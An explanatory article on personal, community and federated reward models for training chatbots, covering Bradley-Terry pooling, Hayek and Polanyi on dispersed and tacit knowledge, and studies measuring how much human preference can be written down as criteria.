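# Decentralized preference modelling with personal, community and federated reward models

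## Why one reward model for everyone may miss what people know

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. It learns from examples of responses that people chose or turned down, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Developers usually train a single pooled reward model on the combined choices of many people, with no record of who chose what. Decentralized preference modelling is a family of alternatives that keep knowledge of what people want closer to them. Some designs give each person a personal reward model, whose scores depend on that person. Others build a community reward model from the judgments of one group with shared norms, or train a common model across many phones or hospitals without collecting the data in one place.

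The case for personal, community and federated reward models rests on a statistical fact about pooling and on an older argument, from economics and philosophy, about knowledge that never reaches a central authority. Neither establishes whether a given local model has learned anything that a pooled one lacks, and the local model may only reproduce part of the pooled one. A model stored on one person's phone is also hard for anyone else to inspect or correct, which matters to the developers, auditors and regulators accountable for what AI systems do.

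### From choices to scores

Developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to learn from human choices. First, they show people a prompt with two responses, ask which is better, and record each answer as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Second, they fit a reward model to the pairs. Third, they train the language model, the program that writes the responses, to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two steps by training the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

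Fitting the reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response A to prompt x. The formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks one response over the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the loss

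$$L = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response in each pair and $y^-$ the rejected one. A pair adds a large penalty if the rejected response outscores the chosen one, and a small penalty if the order is right.

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 70 prefer A. If a single reward model scores A higher than B by d, its loss is $70\log(1+e^{-d}) + 30\log(1+e^{d})$. This is lowest at d = ln(70/30), about 0.85, where the model gives a 70% probability that a person prefers A. The model then ranks A above B for everyone, which is wrong for the 30 people who prefer B. More data from the same population would not help, since 1,000 people who split 700 to 300 produce the same gap.

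Training the language model can make the imbalance much worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where β controls how strongly training favours responses with a high score r. If the model was equally likely to write A or B before training, it writes A 70% of the time at β = 1. At β = 5, the odds are about 69 to 1 in favour of A, so the model almost never writes B, which three people in ten prefer.

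A 70/30 split can arise in more than one way. Everyone might waver and pick A seven times in ten, or 70 people might always want A and 30 always want B. The pooled data look the same in both cases. A single score summarizes the first case fairly, but in the second it gets the same 30 people wrong every time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model as input. Their main example is the identity of the person choosing. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training steers the chatbot away from the subject. The majority gains a little and poorer students lose a great deal. If eight students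 in ten each lose one point of usefulness from reading about the grant and two in ten each gain ten points, including the information raises average usefulness. But a comparison records only which response a student prefers, not by how much, so the pooled model still gives a lower score to responses that mention the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, Bradley-Terry training ranks them by Borda count, a measure named after an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a randomly drawn rival. Halpern and colleagues explain that a response nearly everyone finds acceptable therefore ranks above one that some people love and others dislike, so pooling can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. This serves a group with unusual standards poorly. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators (the people who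 supply the comparisons) may have reason to misreport their preferences to pull the shared model their way. Someone whose choices train only their own model has much less to gain from misreporting.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual votes from two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why. Length was a factor in around four in ten, while mistakes in the responses played a part in only 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the rest came down to taste or a vague prompt. In theory, a pooled model should give contested pairs smaller reward gaps, since a 95/5 split calls for a gap of 2.9 and a 70/30 split for 0.85. But the trained models mostly gave them gaps similar to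 those of agreed pairs, even when training used every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's.

Both groups of researchers propose reward models that output a range of scores instead of a single number. Such a model can flag a pair of responses as contested, but without some information about the person using the chatbot, it cannot predict whether that person agrees with the majority or the minority.

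### Hayek and Polanyi

The older argument comes from a dispute about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked what a central authority would need to allocate a society's resources well. It could calculate the answer if it had all the facts, but nobody ever does. Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but it would lack knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone in a week. Such knowledge can be used only if the decisions that depend on it are left to the people who have it or made with their active help.

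Hayek also argued that statistical reports cannot give a central planner what individuals know, because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. So the planner has to leave some decisions to "the man on the spot". A pooled reward model is a statistic of this kind, since it leaves out who made each choice and in what circumstances. The parallel applies to preferences as well as facts, because Hayek also wrote of "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

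Hayek's essay also argues that the "man on the spot" does not know enough on his own and needs some signal about the wider world, a point that gets less attention in discussions of AI. In a market, prices provide this signal. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without knowing whether a mine closed or a new use appeared. Judgments about good behaviour have no equally convenient signal. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) makes this point about ethical knowledge inside software companies. A decentralized reward model therefore needs a substitute for prices. The common one is to average what the local models have learned, but this produces the kind of statistic that Hayek distrusted.

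The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) starts *Tacit Knowing* from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even hold a false theory of it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) gives the correct theory, that the rider must steer into a curve whose radius grows with the square of the speed and shrinks with the angle of imbalance, and remarks that nobody learns to ride by memorizing it. Similarly, we recognize a face by relying on many small features while attending to the whole, and if we turn our attention to the features, we tend to lose sight of the whole. Medical students spend weeks learning to see the shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teacher can point and correct, but the students have to discover for themselves what the teacher cannot put into words, and they are unable to explain it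 afterwards.

One of his examples resembles how reward models learn. To build a likeness of a suspect, the British police of the time used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The witness picked the nearest match from each set, which was possible even for someone who could not describe the face. Preference pairs rely on the same ability, and Halpern and colleagues justify RLHF on the grounds that people recognize acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it.

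### Dispersed, tacit and short-lived

Hayek and Polanyi made different points about knowledge, though writers on AI often treat them as one. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay against AI-run economies, moves straight from knowledge of time and place to tacit knowledge, and Gogoll describes the local knowledge in Hayek's account as "often tacit". Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the word "tacit". According to *Hayek on tacit knowledge* (Oguz, 2010), he took up Polanyi's term in the 1960s and even then stopped short of endorsing its implications. The difference matters here because there are three separate claims to consider, and they call for different remedies.

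One claim is that knowledge is dispersed, meaning that different people know different things. Much of this knowledge is easy to put into words. A shipper could report a half-empty steamer in one sentence, and a user who likes short answers can type "keep it short". When people can state what they know, asking them may work as well as training a model for each of them.

The fact that knowledge is tacit is not by itself a reason to decentralize reward models. Almost everyone can recognize a friendly tone, for example, though few could define one. If an ability is widely shared, a pooled model trained on everyone's choices should learn it, and will have far more data than any personal model. The case for a local model requires knowledge that is hard to state and also varies between people or communities.

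Knowledge can be more or less tacit. Polanyi allowed that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill after the fact. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 US adults make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions, and two past choices were enough to match the instructions. So the choices carried information that the participants had failed to write down. But when an AI system in the participants' position wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. The preferences could be put into words, but most people had trouble doing so. Taste in prose or bedside manner may be harder to describe than taste in lotteries. *Verifiable, Articulable,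 and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tries to measure how much of a creative preference people can't put into words, but avoids claiming that this part is tacit knowledge.

Hayek also stressed that knowledge goes out of date, because he thought economic problems arise only when things change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and fixed. The remedy is fresh data and frequent updates, since even a personal reward model can be as out of date as a pooled one if it is left unchanged for a year.

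### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption made so far that a reward model should match what people prefer. It argues against aggregating preferences, partly because recorded choices may not reflect people's considered views. Many people might enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories on request and also think, on reflection, that nobody should build one. Adding up what they enjoy reveals little about what they think should be built. Annotators in RLHF also mostly judge responses against standards of helpfulness or harmlessness rather than by their own wishes. And if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, counting everyone equally builds that failure into the model. The paper supports sometimes giving extra weight to the people a harm affects most, partly because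 they tend to know more about it.

They also cite Hayek to argue that no single AI system could gather and optimize the preferences of all humanity, and they doubt that any developer would have the incentive to build an impartial one. These objections apply only weakly to reward models, because ranking chatbot responses is a far smaller job than planning the world's production, but the point about majorities that fail to notice a harm applies fully.

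Instead of using aggregate preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following standards for its particular role that the affected people have negotiated. This partly supports community reward models, but it supports personal ones much less. They reject one person's preferences as a target for a general assistant because such preferences shift over time, depend on context and may be unacceptable to others. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. If they are right, a personal reward model can capture its owner's preferences perfectly and still be a bad guide to what an assistant should do.

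### What can be local

"Local" can refer to the data, to the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), or to the authority to decide what the model should value. A system can be local in one of these senses without being local in the others. A phone can keep its owner's preference pairs on the device while helping to train one model for everybody. A company can store separate weights for each customer in its own data centre, along with all the customers' data. And a patients' group might decide what counts as good care while a contractor does all the storage and training.

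Each arrangement creates a different obstacle to oversight, the ability of a developer, auditor or regulator to inspect and correct what a model learned. If the data stay on the device, a safety team cannot read the preference pairs to look for abuse or sabotage. If every user has different weights, there is no single model to test before release. If authority is local, a developer may find a fault but have no right to fix it.

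Gogoll takes from Jensen and Meckling the economists' rule of thumb that when knowledge is hard to pass on, the people who hold it should make the decision, even though this creates problems of control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens the rule because it can codify local knowledge that used to be tacit and inseparable from its holder. In a comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb applies this to a firm, where headquarters gains access to what its local people know and no longer needs them to make the decision. A reward model codifies knowledge in this way. A company that holds a copy of a clinic's reward model can apply the clinic's judgment without asking the clinic, so learning from local people may move authority away from them. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that no dataset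 captures the whole of such judgment, because someone has already decided what to record. This holds for preference pairs, which record only the prompt, the responses and the choice. Whoever designs the comparison screen therefore also has some authority over the result, wherever the data are stored.

Federated learning is the main technique for keeping data local. A server sends the current model to a set of clients, which may be phones, people or institutions such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The server combines the changes and begins another round. Google used the method early on to improve next-word prediction in its phone keyboard. The weight changes can still reveal information about the clients' data, so designers often add encryption or random noise.

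FedAvg, the basic method of combining clients' models, takes a weighted average. If client k has $n_k$ of the n examples in total and returns weights $w_k$, the new shared model is $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,w_k$. In the earlier example of 100 people, suppose one client holds the 70 who prefer A and another holds the 30 who prefer B. The first client's data push the score gap up and the second client's push it down. If each client takes one training step per round, the weighted average equals the step a pooled model would take, and the shared model settles at the same gap of 0.85. The server never sees anyone's choices, but the same 30 people still get the wrong ranking. In practice, clients take several steps before returning their weights, so the result differs somewhat from pooled training, but it is still one model for everybody.

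Developers can make the parameters local with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a larger model whose own weights usually stay frozen. In the most common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. That is small enough to give every user their own adapter, and to keep it on a phone if the phone can also run the larger model. But an adapter works only with the larger model, so each user's reward model still includes whatever the larger model learned from pooled training.

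### Three tests for a local model

A personal or community reward model should predict its holder's real choices better than a pooled model does, on pairs that neither saw in training. In the 70/30 example, the pooled model is right for 70% of people, and personal models could in principle reach 100%. Real gains will be smaller because people don't always choose consistently. A local model may also win only because it started from a stronger base or saw more data in total, so a fair comparison has to control for both. Simulated users are weaker evidence than real ones because a researcher who writes a user's preferences as a rule has already put them into words.

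A reward model may accurately predict the choices of someone with ordinary tastes by falling back on what most people like. One way to test whether it is using that person's data is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, then train or prompt the model again. If its scores flip, it was following the person's data, but if they barely move, it was relying on the preferences pooled from many people. A flip is a mixed result for oversight, because a model that follows any reversal will also follow a user who prefers dangerous answers.

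The hardest test of a local model is whether it captures more than its holder could have written down. The model can be compared with a judge, human or machine, that works from criteria for quality set out in words. Ellis and Huang's results suggest running the comparison twice, once with the criteria that people write for themselves and once with the best criteria that anyone can write for them. A model that outperforms only the people's own criteria has saved them the work of putting their preferences into words. It would have to outperform both sets to count as evidence of tacit knowledge.

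## How much of a shared preference cannot be written down

If a community's standards can be written out in full, a list of criteria will work just as well as its own reward model. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Alexander Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much such lists leave out. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields (software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour) and 317 million human judgments of those texts.

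The researchers gathered all of these judgments from decisions that people had already made, such as conferences accepting papers, editors filling a homepage and Reddit users voting on jokes. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are totals of votes, likes and other reactions. The dataset has 42 prediction tasks, but comparisons across tasks use only the 28 for which the researchers had a complete set of models.

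### Programs, criteria and choices

For each task, the researchers built three predictors of the same outcome. The first uses programs that can check, for example, whether a code patch passes its tests. The second adds articulated criteria, which are standards written out so that a judge can apply them. A language model scores each text against instructions such as "every inference warranted, no jumps", and another model learns how much weight to give each score. The third, the "full model", takes the text itself as input and learns directly from people's choices. It consists of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight language model, and a LoRA adapter trained for the task. It is in effect a pooled reward model, although it was trained on texts marked as preferred or not preferred rather than on preference pairs.

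The three predictors are nested. Anything a program checks can also be described in words, and a text contains all the information in its scores on a list of criteria, so with enough data, each should predict at least as well as the one before. The improvement from programs to criteria is the verifiability gap, and the improvement from criteria to the full model is the articulability gap.

The researchers measure accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly drawn preferred text than to a randomly drawn text that was not preferred. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1, so only the part above 0.5 counts as signal. The share of the signal that criteria capture is

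$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

One task is to predict which stories get many upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories in reply to a prompt. Programs reach an AUC of 0.609, articulated criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, which leaves an articulability gap of 43%. These are shares of what the full model can predict, and it still ranks about one pair of stories in five in the wrong order.

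### Signals that have nothing to do with quality

Upvotes depend on more than a story's quality. Posting time and position in the thread predict them with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the text. A full model may pick up traces of such factors in the writing, in which case its lead over the criteria would be weak evidence about taste.

To correct for this, the researchers listed 70 features of the story task that they considered spurious, including very short paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks. They then subtracted the part of the full model's scores that these features could predict. The full model's AUC fell to 0.737, which raises the articulated share from 57% to 70%. In a separate check, they compared stories only with others from the same fifth of the posting order, and the gap shrank by about 30%.

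The subtraction is deliberately harsh. A longer story may also be a better one, in which case removing the effect of length removes some quality too. Still, the full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks that received this correction, which is a reason for caution about the headline numbers. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten as uninformative. On stories, the full model was still improving as it received more training data, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

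Acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is one of the ten. The full model's AUC drops from 0.777 to 0.654 after the correction, slightly below the criteria's 0.668. One of the strongest spurious features was unidiomatic English. A model trained on reviewers' decisions can learn to mark papers down for being written by non-native speakers, which no conference would tell its reviewers to do. Some of what people leave out of their written standards is prejudice, and a reward model may learn it along with their taste.

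### Differences between fields

On average, criteria capture at least 85% of the signal in software, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more, with gaps of up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. The table shows results for one task from each field, before correction for spurious features.

| Outcome | Programs | Articulated criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
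|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes, Reddit | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Joke upvotes, Reddit | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| US agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

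Humour was hard to check with programs but fairly easy to describe, though the researchers had expected it to be among the hardest fields to put into words. A criterion about misdirection and reveal was among the best predictors of a joke's score. What people are judging seems to matter more than the field. The gap averages 30% when they judge a whole composition, such as a story or a paper, and 13% when they judge an answer to a stated problem. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

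### Collective tacit knowledge

Gaps also tend to be larger when more people contribute to a judgment, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins, who divides tacit knowledge by where it comes from. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. The group's norms change too often for anyone to write them down, and members learn them by taking part. Collins and Martin Kusch give the example of writing a genuine love letter, which no fixed rule can cover because people keep changing what counts as genuine.

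The correlation is weak evidence for this idea because the number of judges mostly reflects the kind of judgment. Crowds vote, while a single editor or a small jury picks winners. People who pick winners may have to defend their choices, which would lead them to choose for reasons they can state. The median gap is 0.022 AUC for expert selections, 0.044 for accept-or-reject verdicts and 0.047 for community votes. Verdicts usually involve far fewer people than votes, yet their gap is almost as large.

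In the citation task, the researchers also told the criteria model how well the most similar papers in the training data had done, and its AUC rose from 0.627 to 0.746. How often a paper is cited depends on what else its field has published, and that information is missing when a judge is given one abstract at a time. A researcher picks it up by reading the field, much as Collins describes, but here a simple lookup closed 46% of the gap. Adding the same kind of information did not improve the results for jokes.

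### Could better criteria close the gap?

The full model's lead might only mean that the researchers missed some good criteria. They used four automated methods to propose criteria and drew on 53,413 standards that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. On the story task, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the AUC levels off at about 0.668.

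To estimate the value of the criteria they never found, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest catch are of known species, few species remain to be found. Write G for the accuracy gained in the latest round of proposals and μ for the share of those proposals that were new. The estimated limit on what remains is

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

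If a round adds 0.004 and 60% of its proposals are new, later rounds can add at most about 0.006, assuming that the search finds valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by stopping past searches early and comparing the limit with what the later rounds added, and the limit held all 30 times. For several tasks, however, the limit is above 0.05, and for the papers that ICLR selects for special presentation, it is large enough to cover the whole gap.

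Weak judges do not seem to fully explain the criteria model's lower AUC. Swapping in judges from other model families changed its AUC by at most 0.031. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge helped only on conference acceptance, where it added at most 0.05 and the best combination reached 0.694, against the full model's 0.777. More complex ways of combining the scores did not help.

No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so an experienced fiction editor might still write better ones. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment showed that results can depend a lot on who writes the instructions. But the automated search covered far more standards than one editor would probably list.

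Most of what readers respond to in a story can apparently be put into words. In one experiment, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes it had received, and the researchers then trained a model on the descriptions and votes alone. With all 76,867 stories, this model reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the criteria, so the descriptions recovered 77% of what the criteria had missed. Removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made no difference in a smaller test. It is harder to state in advance which of the things described will win votes, and the model needed thousands of examples to learn that.

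This also makes oversight harder, even with a single central model. Two language models read texts that the full model had judged correctly and the criteria had not, and proposed explanations. Adding these explanations to the criteria closed at most 0.025 of the gap on any task. Another attempt was to find features inside the full model that tracked its advantage on stories and describe the 12 strongest in words. Judges' scores based on those descriptions barely matched the features. An auditor can test which texts such a model prefers, but cannot get a reliable list of reasons from it.

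### Choosing by written criteria

AUC averages over all pairs of texts, while a reward model often has to pick the best of a few responses to one prompt. The researchers therefore measured selection regret. They took groups of texts that had competed with each other, let the criteria model and the full model each choose one, and checked which choices people had preferred. Regret is the full model's success rate minus the criteria model's.

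Across 523 story prompts, the full model chose a story that readers had favoured 72.8% of the time and the criteria model did so 66.7% of the time, so the regret was 6.1 percentage points. A random choice would have succeeded 54.2% of the time. When only one of the two models was right, it was the full model 101 times and the criteria model 69 times. On accepted answers to mathematics questions, the regret was 6.7 points.

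Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks. Three of these are peer-review tasks where papers did not compete in groups, so their regret figures just repeat the gap in AUC. Among the other ten, only story upvotes and two mathematics tasks have confidence intervals that exclude zero. Criteria thus lead to worse choices in some settings, but most of the tasks have too little data to tell.

Spangher and colleagues go further and argue that choosing texts by stated criteria loses the preferences people have not stated. This would be a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. To test this, they had several language models write stories, jokes and mathematics answers, added some written by humans, and had the criteria model and the full model rank them. For one story prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model ranked a scene full of dialogue and rising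 tension above a quiet first-person account with no dialogue, while the full model ranked them the other way round.

If stressing the criteria loses something, the full model should rank the criteria model's favourites lower than the criteria model ranks the full model's favourites. The paper's main text gives these average ranks as the 60th and 70th percentiles, but the detailed results in its appendix give the 69th and 71st. That difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and it is reversed for mathematics answers. Nobody rated the generated texts, so it is not known which model's choices are better. The researchers also did not train a language model on either score. The loss they describe is plausible, but the regret results on human writing are better evidence for it than this experiment.

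### Tacit knowledge can still be collected

The full model gained its advantage from central training on the pooled choices of many people. The readers of r/WritingPrompts could not have written down a complete set of rules for a good story, but the researchers did not need one because they had the readers' votes. A central model can therefore learn tacit knowledge.

This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI can codify local knowledge. They develop it using a model of a headquarters and two local managers, as in a café chain with two branches. Each manager's premises are useless without local knowledge, such as what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They use the model to work out who should own the premises, since ownership affects how much effort each party puts in.

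If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the manager should own the premises. Headquarters could not run them alone, and a manager who owns them keeps the benefit of learning about the neighbourhood even if the partnership fails. If the knowledge can move, headquarters can coordinate both branches. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the fraction of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, the manager's incentive to make an effort is proportional to λ/6 under central ownership and 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. The first is larger when

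$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

At α = 0.2, for example, central ownership is better if coordination raises returns by more than 60%. This is a sufficient condition, so central ownership may be better even when coordination raises returns by less.

Reward models fit the first half of this argument well, since CreativePreferences shows that a central model can learn standards that people struggle to explain. The paper doesn't show that one organization should control that model. That depends on how valuable coordination is and how people's incentives change. For example, if a forum's readers stop voting because a model now does the judging, the forum will not produce new judgments for the model's next version.

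A follower of Hayek could reply that the collection is never complete or current. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machine learning does worse on rare situations and that predictive models handle highly idiosyncratic preferences poorly, though they expect the human advantage to shrink. They add that privacy law may stop anyone from pooling the data. A clinic's choices between two draft letters to a patient, for example, are not public in the way upvotes are.

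CreativePreferences also gives some support to Hayek's point that knowledge goes out of date. A full model trained on jokes up to 2018 beat the criteria by only 0.007 on jokes from 2019 and 2020, compared with 0.060 for a model trained on all years. A model trained on press releases up to 2021 did worse than the criteria at predicting which later ones journalists would pick up. Part of the decline may come from less training data. The older models lost little on conference decisions and BBC readership. Where tastes change quickly, a central model needs a steady supply of new choices from the people whose standards it copies.

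### Shared standards and personal taste

The study has much less to say about personal reward models. It divides a preference for text X into four parts:

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

V is what programs can check, A is what criteria add and T is the articulability gap. The last term, ε, combines random noise with personal preference, so a reader's love of stories that everyone else dislikes counts as noise. The study measures how much preference a group shares but has not written down. This is evidence for community reward models, but it cannot show whether one person's unusual taste is learnable.

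A few tasks come closer to individual taste. On Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, a user can offer a reward, called a bounty, and decide alone who gets it. If the full model's advantage came from learning these users' personal tastes, it should shrink for users who were absent from its training data. On the mathematics site, its lead over the criteria model was 0.029 for users in the training data and 0.032 for new ones. Adding the identity of the user who offered the bounty to the criteria model closed 5% of the gap overall and 23% among users who had offered at least five bounties. The larger effect among frequent users may reflect some personal taste, but most of what the full model learned seems to be common to the site.

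### Separate criteria for each subfield

The gap might also come from pooling groups with different tastes. Suppose horror readers want dread and comedy readers want jokes. One set of weights for all stories would describe neither group well, while a full model could recognize the genre and adjust. The gap would then reflect disagreement between groups that could each state their own standards fully.

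The researchers tested this on eight tasks by fitting a separate criteria model to each subfield, such as a story genre or a government agency. The gap did not close. Within story genres, it was 0.126 with shared weights and 0.135 with separate weights. On whether agencies responded to public comments, it grew from 0.032 with shared weights to 0.113 with separate ones. Searching for new criteria for each agency did not help either.

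The shared model did better within every subfield than the separate models, many of which had a tenth of the data or less. This makes it harder to dismiss the articulability gap as a mixture of local standards that someone could list group by group. It also shows the disadvantage of splitting the data. A community reward model also gives up data to fit local standards, so it can do worse than a pooled model even if its community does have distinctive standards.

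Content moderation was an exception. The researchers used one set of criteria to predict which posts moderators had removed from nine Reddit forums. For the four forums with longer posts, a shared criteria model reached an AUC of 0.606, while separate models reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what looked tacit here was disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered. The amount of data may partly explain the contrast, since each of these forums supplied more than 10,000 posts and each agency supplied fewer than 500 comments.

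In all these tests, the researchers split up the criteria model. A community reward model, such as one trained on a single Reddit forum, has to outperform a stronger baseline, a pooled model that is also trained on people's choices and can often identify the community from the text.

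## A separate reward model for each person

The most direct way to test whether one person's taste can be learned is to train a reward model on that person's choices alone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) compared eight methods, including individual and pooled reward models, on three datasets. The study kept all the data in one place, so only the weights were local.

### Simulated users and real annotators

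Two of the three datasets contain no real users. P-SOUPS has six simulated users, each with written preferences about a response's expertise, informativeness and style. Its designers deliberately chose opposing preferences, so the users disagree on 100% of pairs. In Personal-LLM, the eight "users" are existing reward models, which disagree on 87% of pairs, though usually only one or two of the eight dissent. The third dataset, TL;DR, comes from people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues used the five annotators who had judged the most pairs, and these five disagree on 49% of pairs.

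The choice of users limits what each dataset can show about tacit knowledge. The preferences in P-SOUPS began as written descriptions, so it cannot show any. The standards of the reward models in Personal-LLM have never been written out, but they are not the standards of any one person. Only TL;DR could contain knowledge that its annotators had but could not put into words.

### Room for personalization

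Disagreement alone does not make a personal reward model worthwhile. Someone who answers at random will disagree with everyone, and there is nothing to learn from their choices. Dong and colleagues therefore define the room for personalization as the gap between how consistent a person is and how well a pooled model already predicts them:

$$\text{room} = \text{consistency} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{pooled}}$$

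The simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the pooled model's accuracy of 49% on P-SOUPS and 74% on Personal-LLM leaves room for gains of 51 and 26 percentage points. The TL;DR data include no repeated choices from which to measure consistency, but Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 90%, by analogy with the reliability of surveys. The pooled model's accuracy on TL;DR is 64%, so the room for gains could be as large as 26 points.

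But most of that gap has little to do with individual taste. The majority vote matches each TL;DR annotator's choices between 81% and 87% of the time, so a pooled model that predicted the majority perfectly would do equally well without knowing whose choice it was predicting. If 90% is the ceiling, only three to nine points require a personal model. The true range is probably a little higher, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the agreement rate.

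### How often people repeat their choices

More recent evidence suggests 90% is too high. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight.

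The best possible model could score higher than this, because both sessions contain some noise. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two independent sessions agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A model that always predicts the usual favourite is right with probability p. If every pair is equally hard, 68% agreement implies that p is 80%. If the person is certain about some pairs and effectively chooses at random on the rest, the maximum accuracy is 68%. The maximum for these ten people is therefore between 68% and 80%, and a sample of 75 pairs adds a good deal of uncertainty.

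For strong preferences, the same calculation gives a ceiling between 74% and 85%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 73% of strong preferences among people whose choices it was not trained on. It scores responses on features such as length and the relevance of personal details, with weights learned from other participants. It also had access to notes about each user. Learning from the user's own choices could add between one and twelve percentage points.

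Some recorded choices may not reflect a stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person rated in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In 20% of the pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

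They found similar problems in judgments of harm. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. A pooled model dilutes such ratings with other people's, whereas an individual model learns only from one person's ratings.

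People's standards can also change as they gain experience. An annotator for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) re-rated a set of images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotator seemed to have become more critical of errors in how the images represented their subjects, so a personal model trained on the first round would be out of date.

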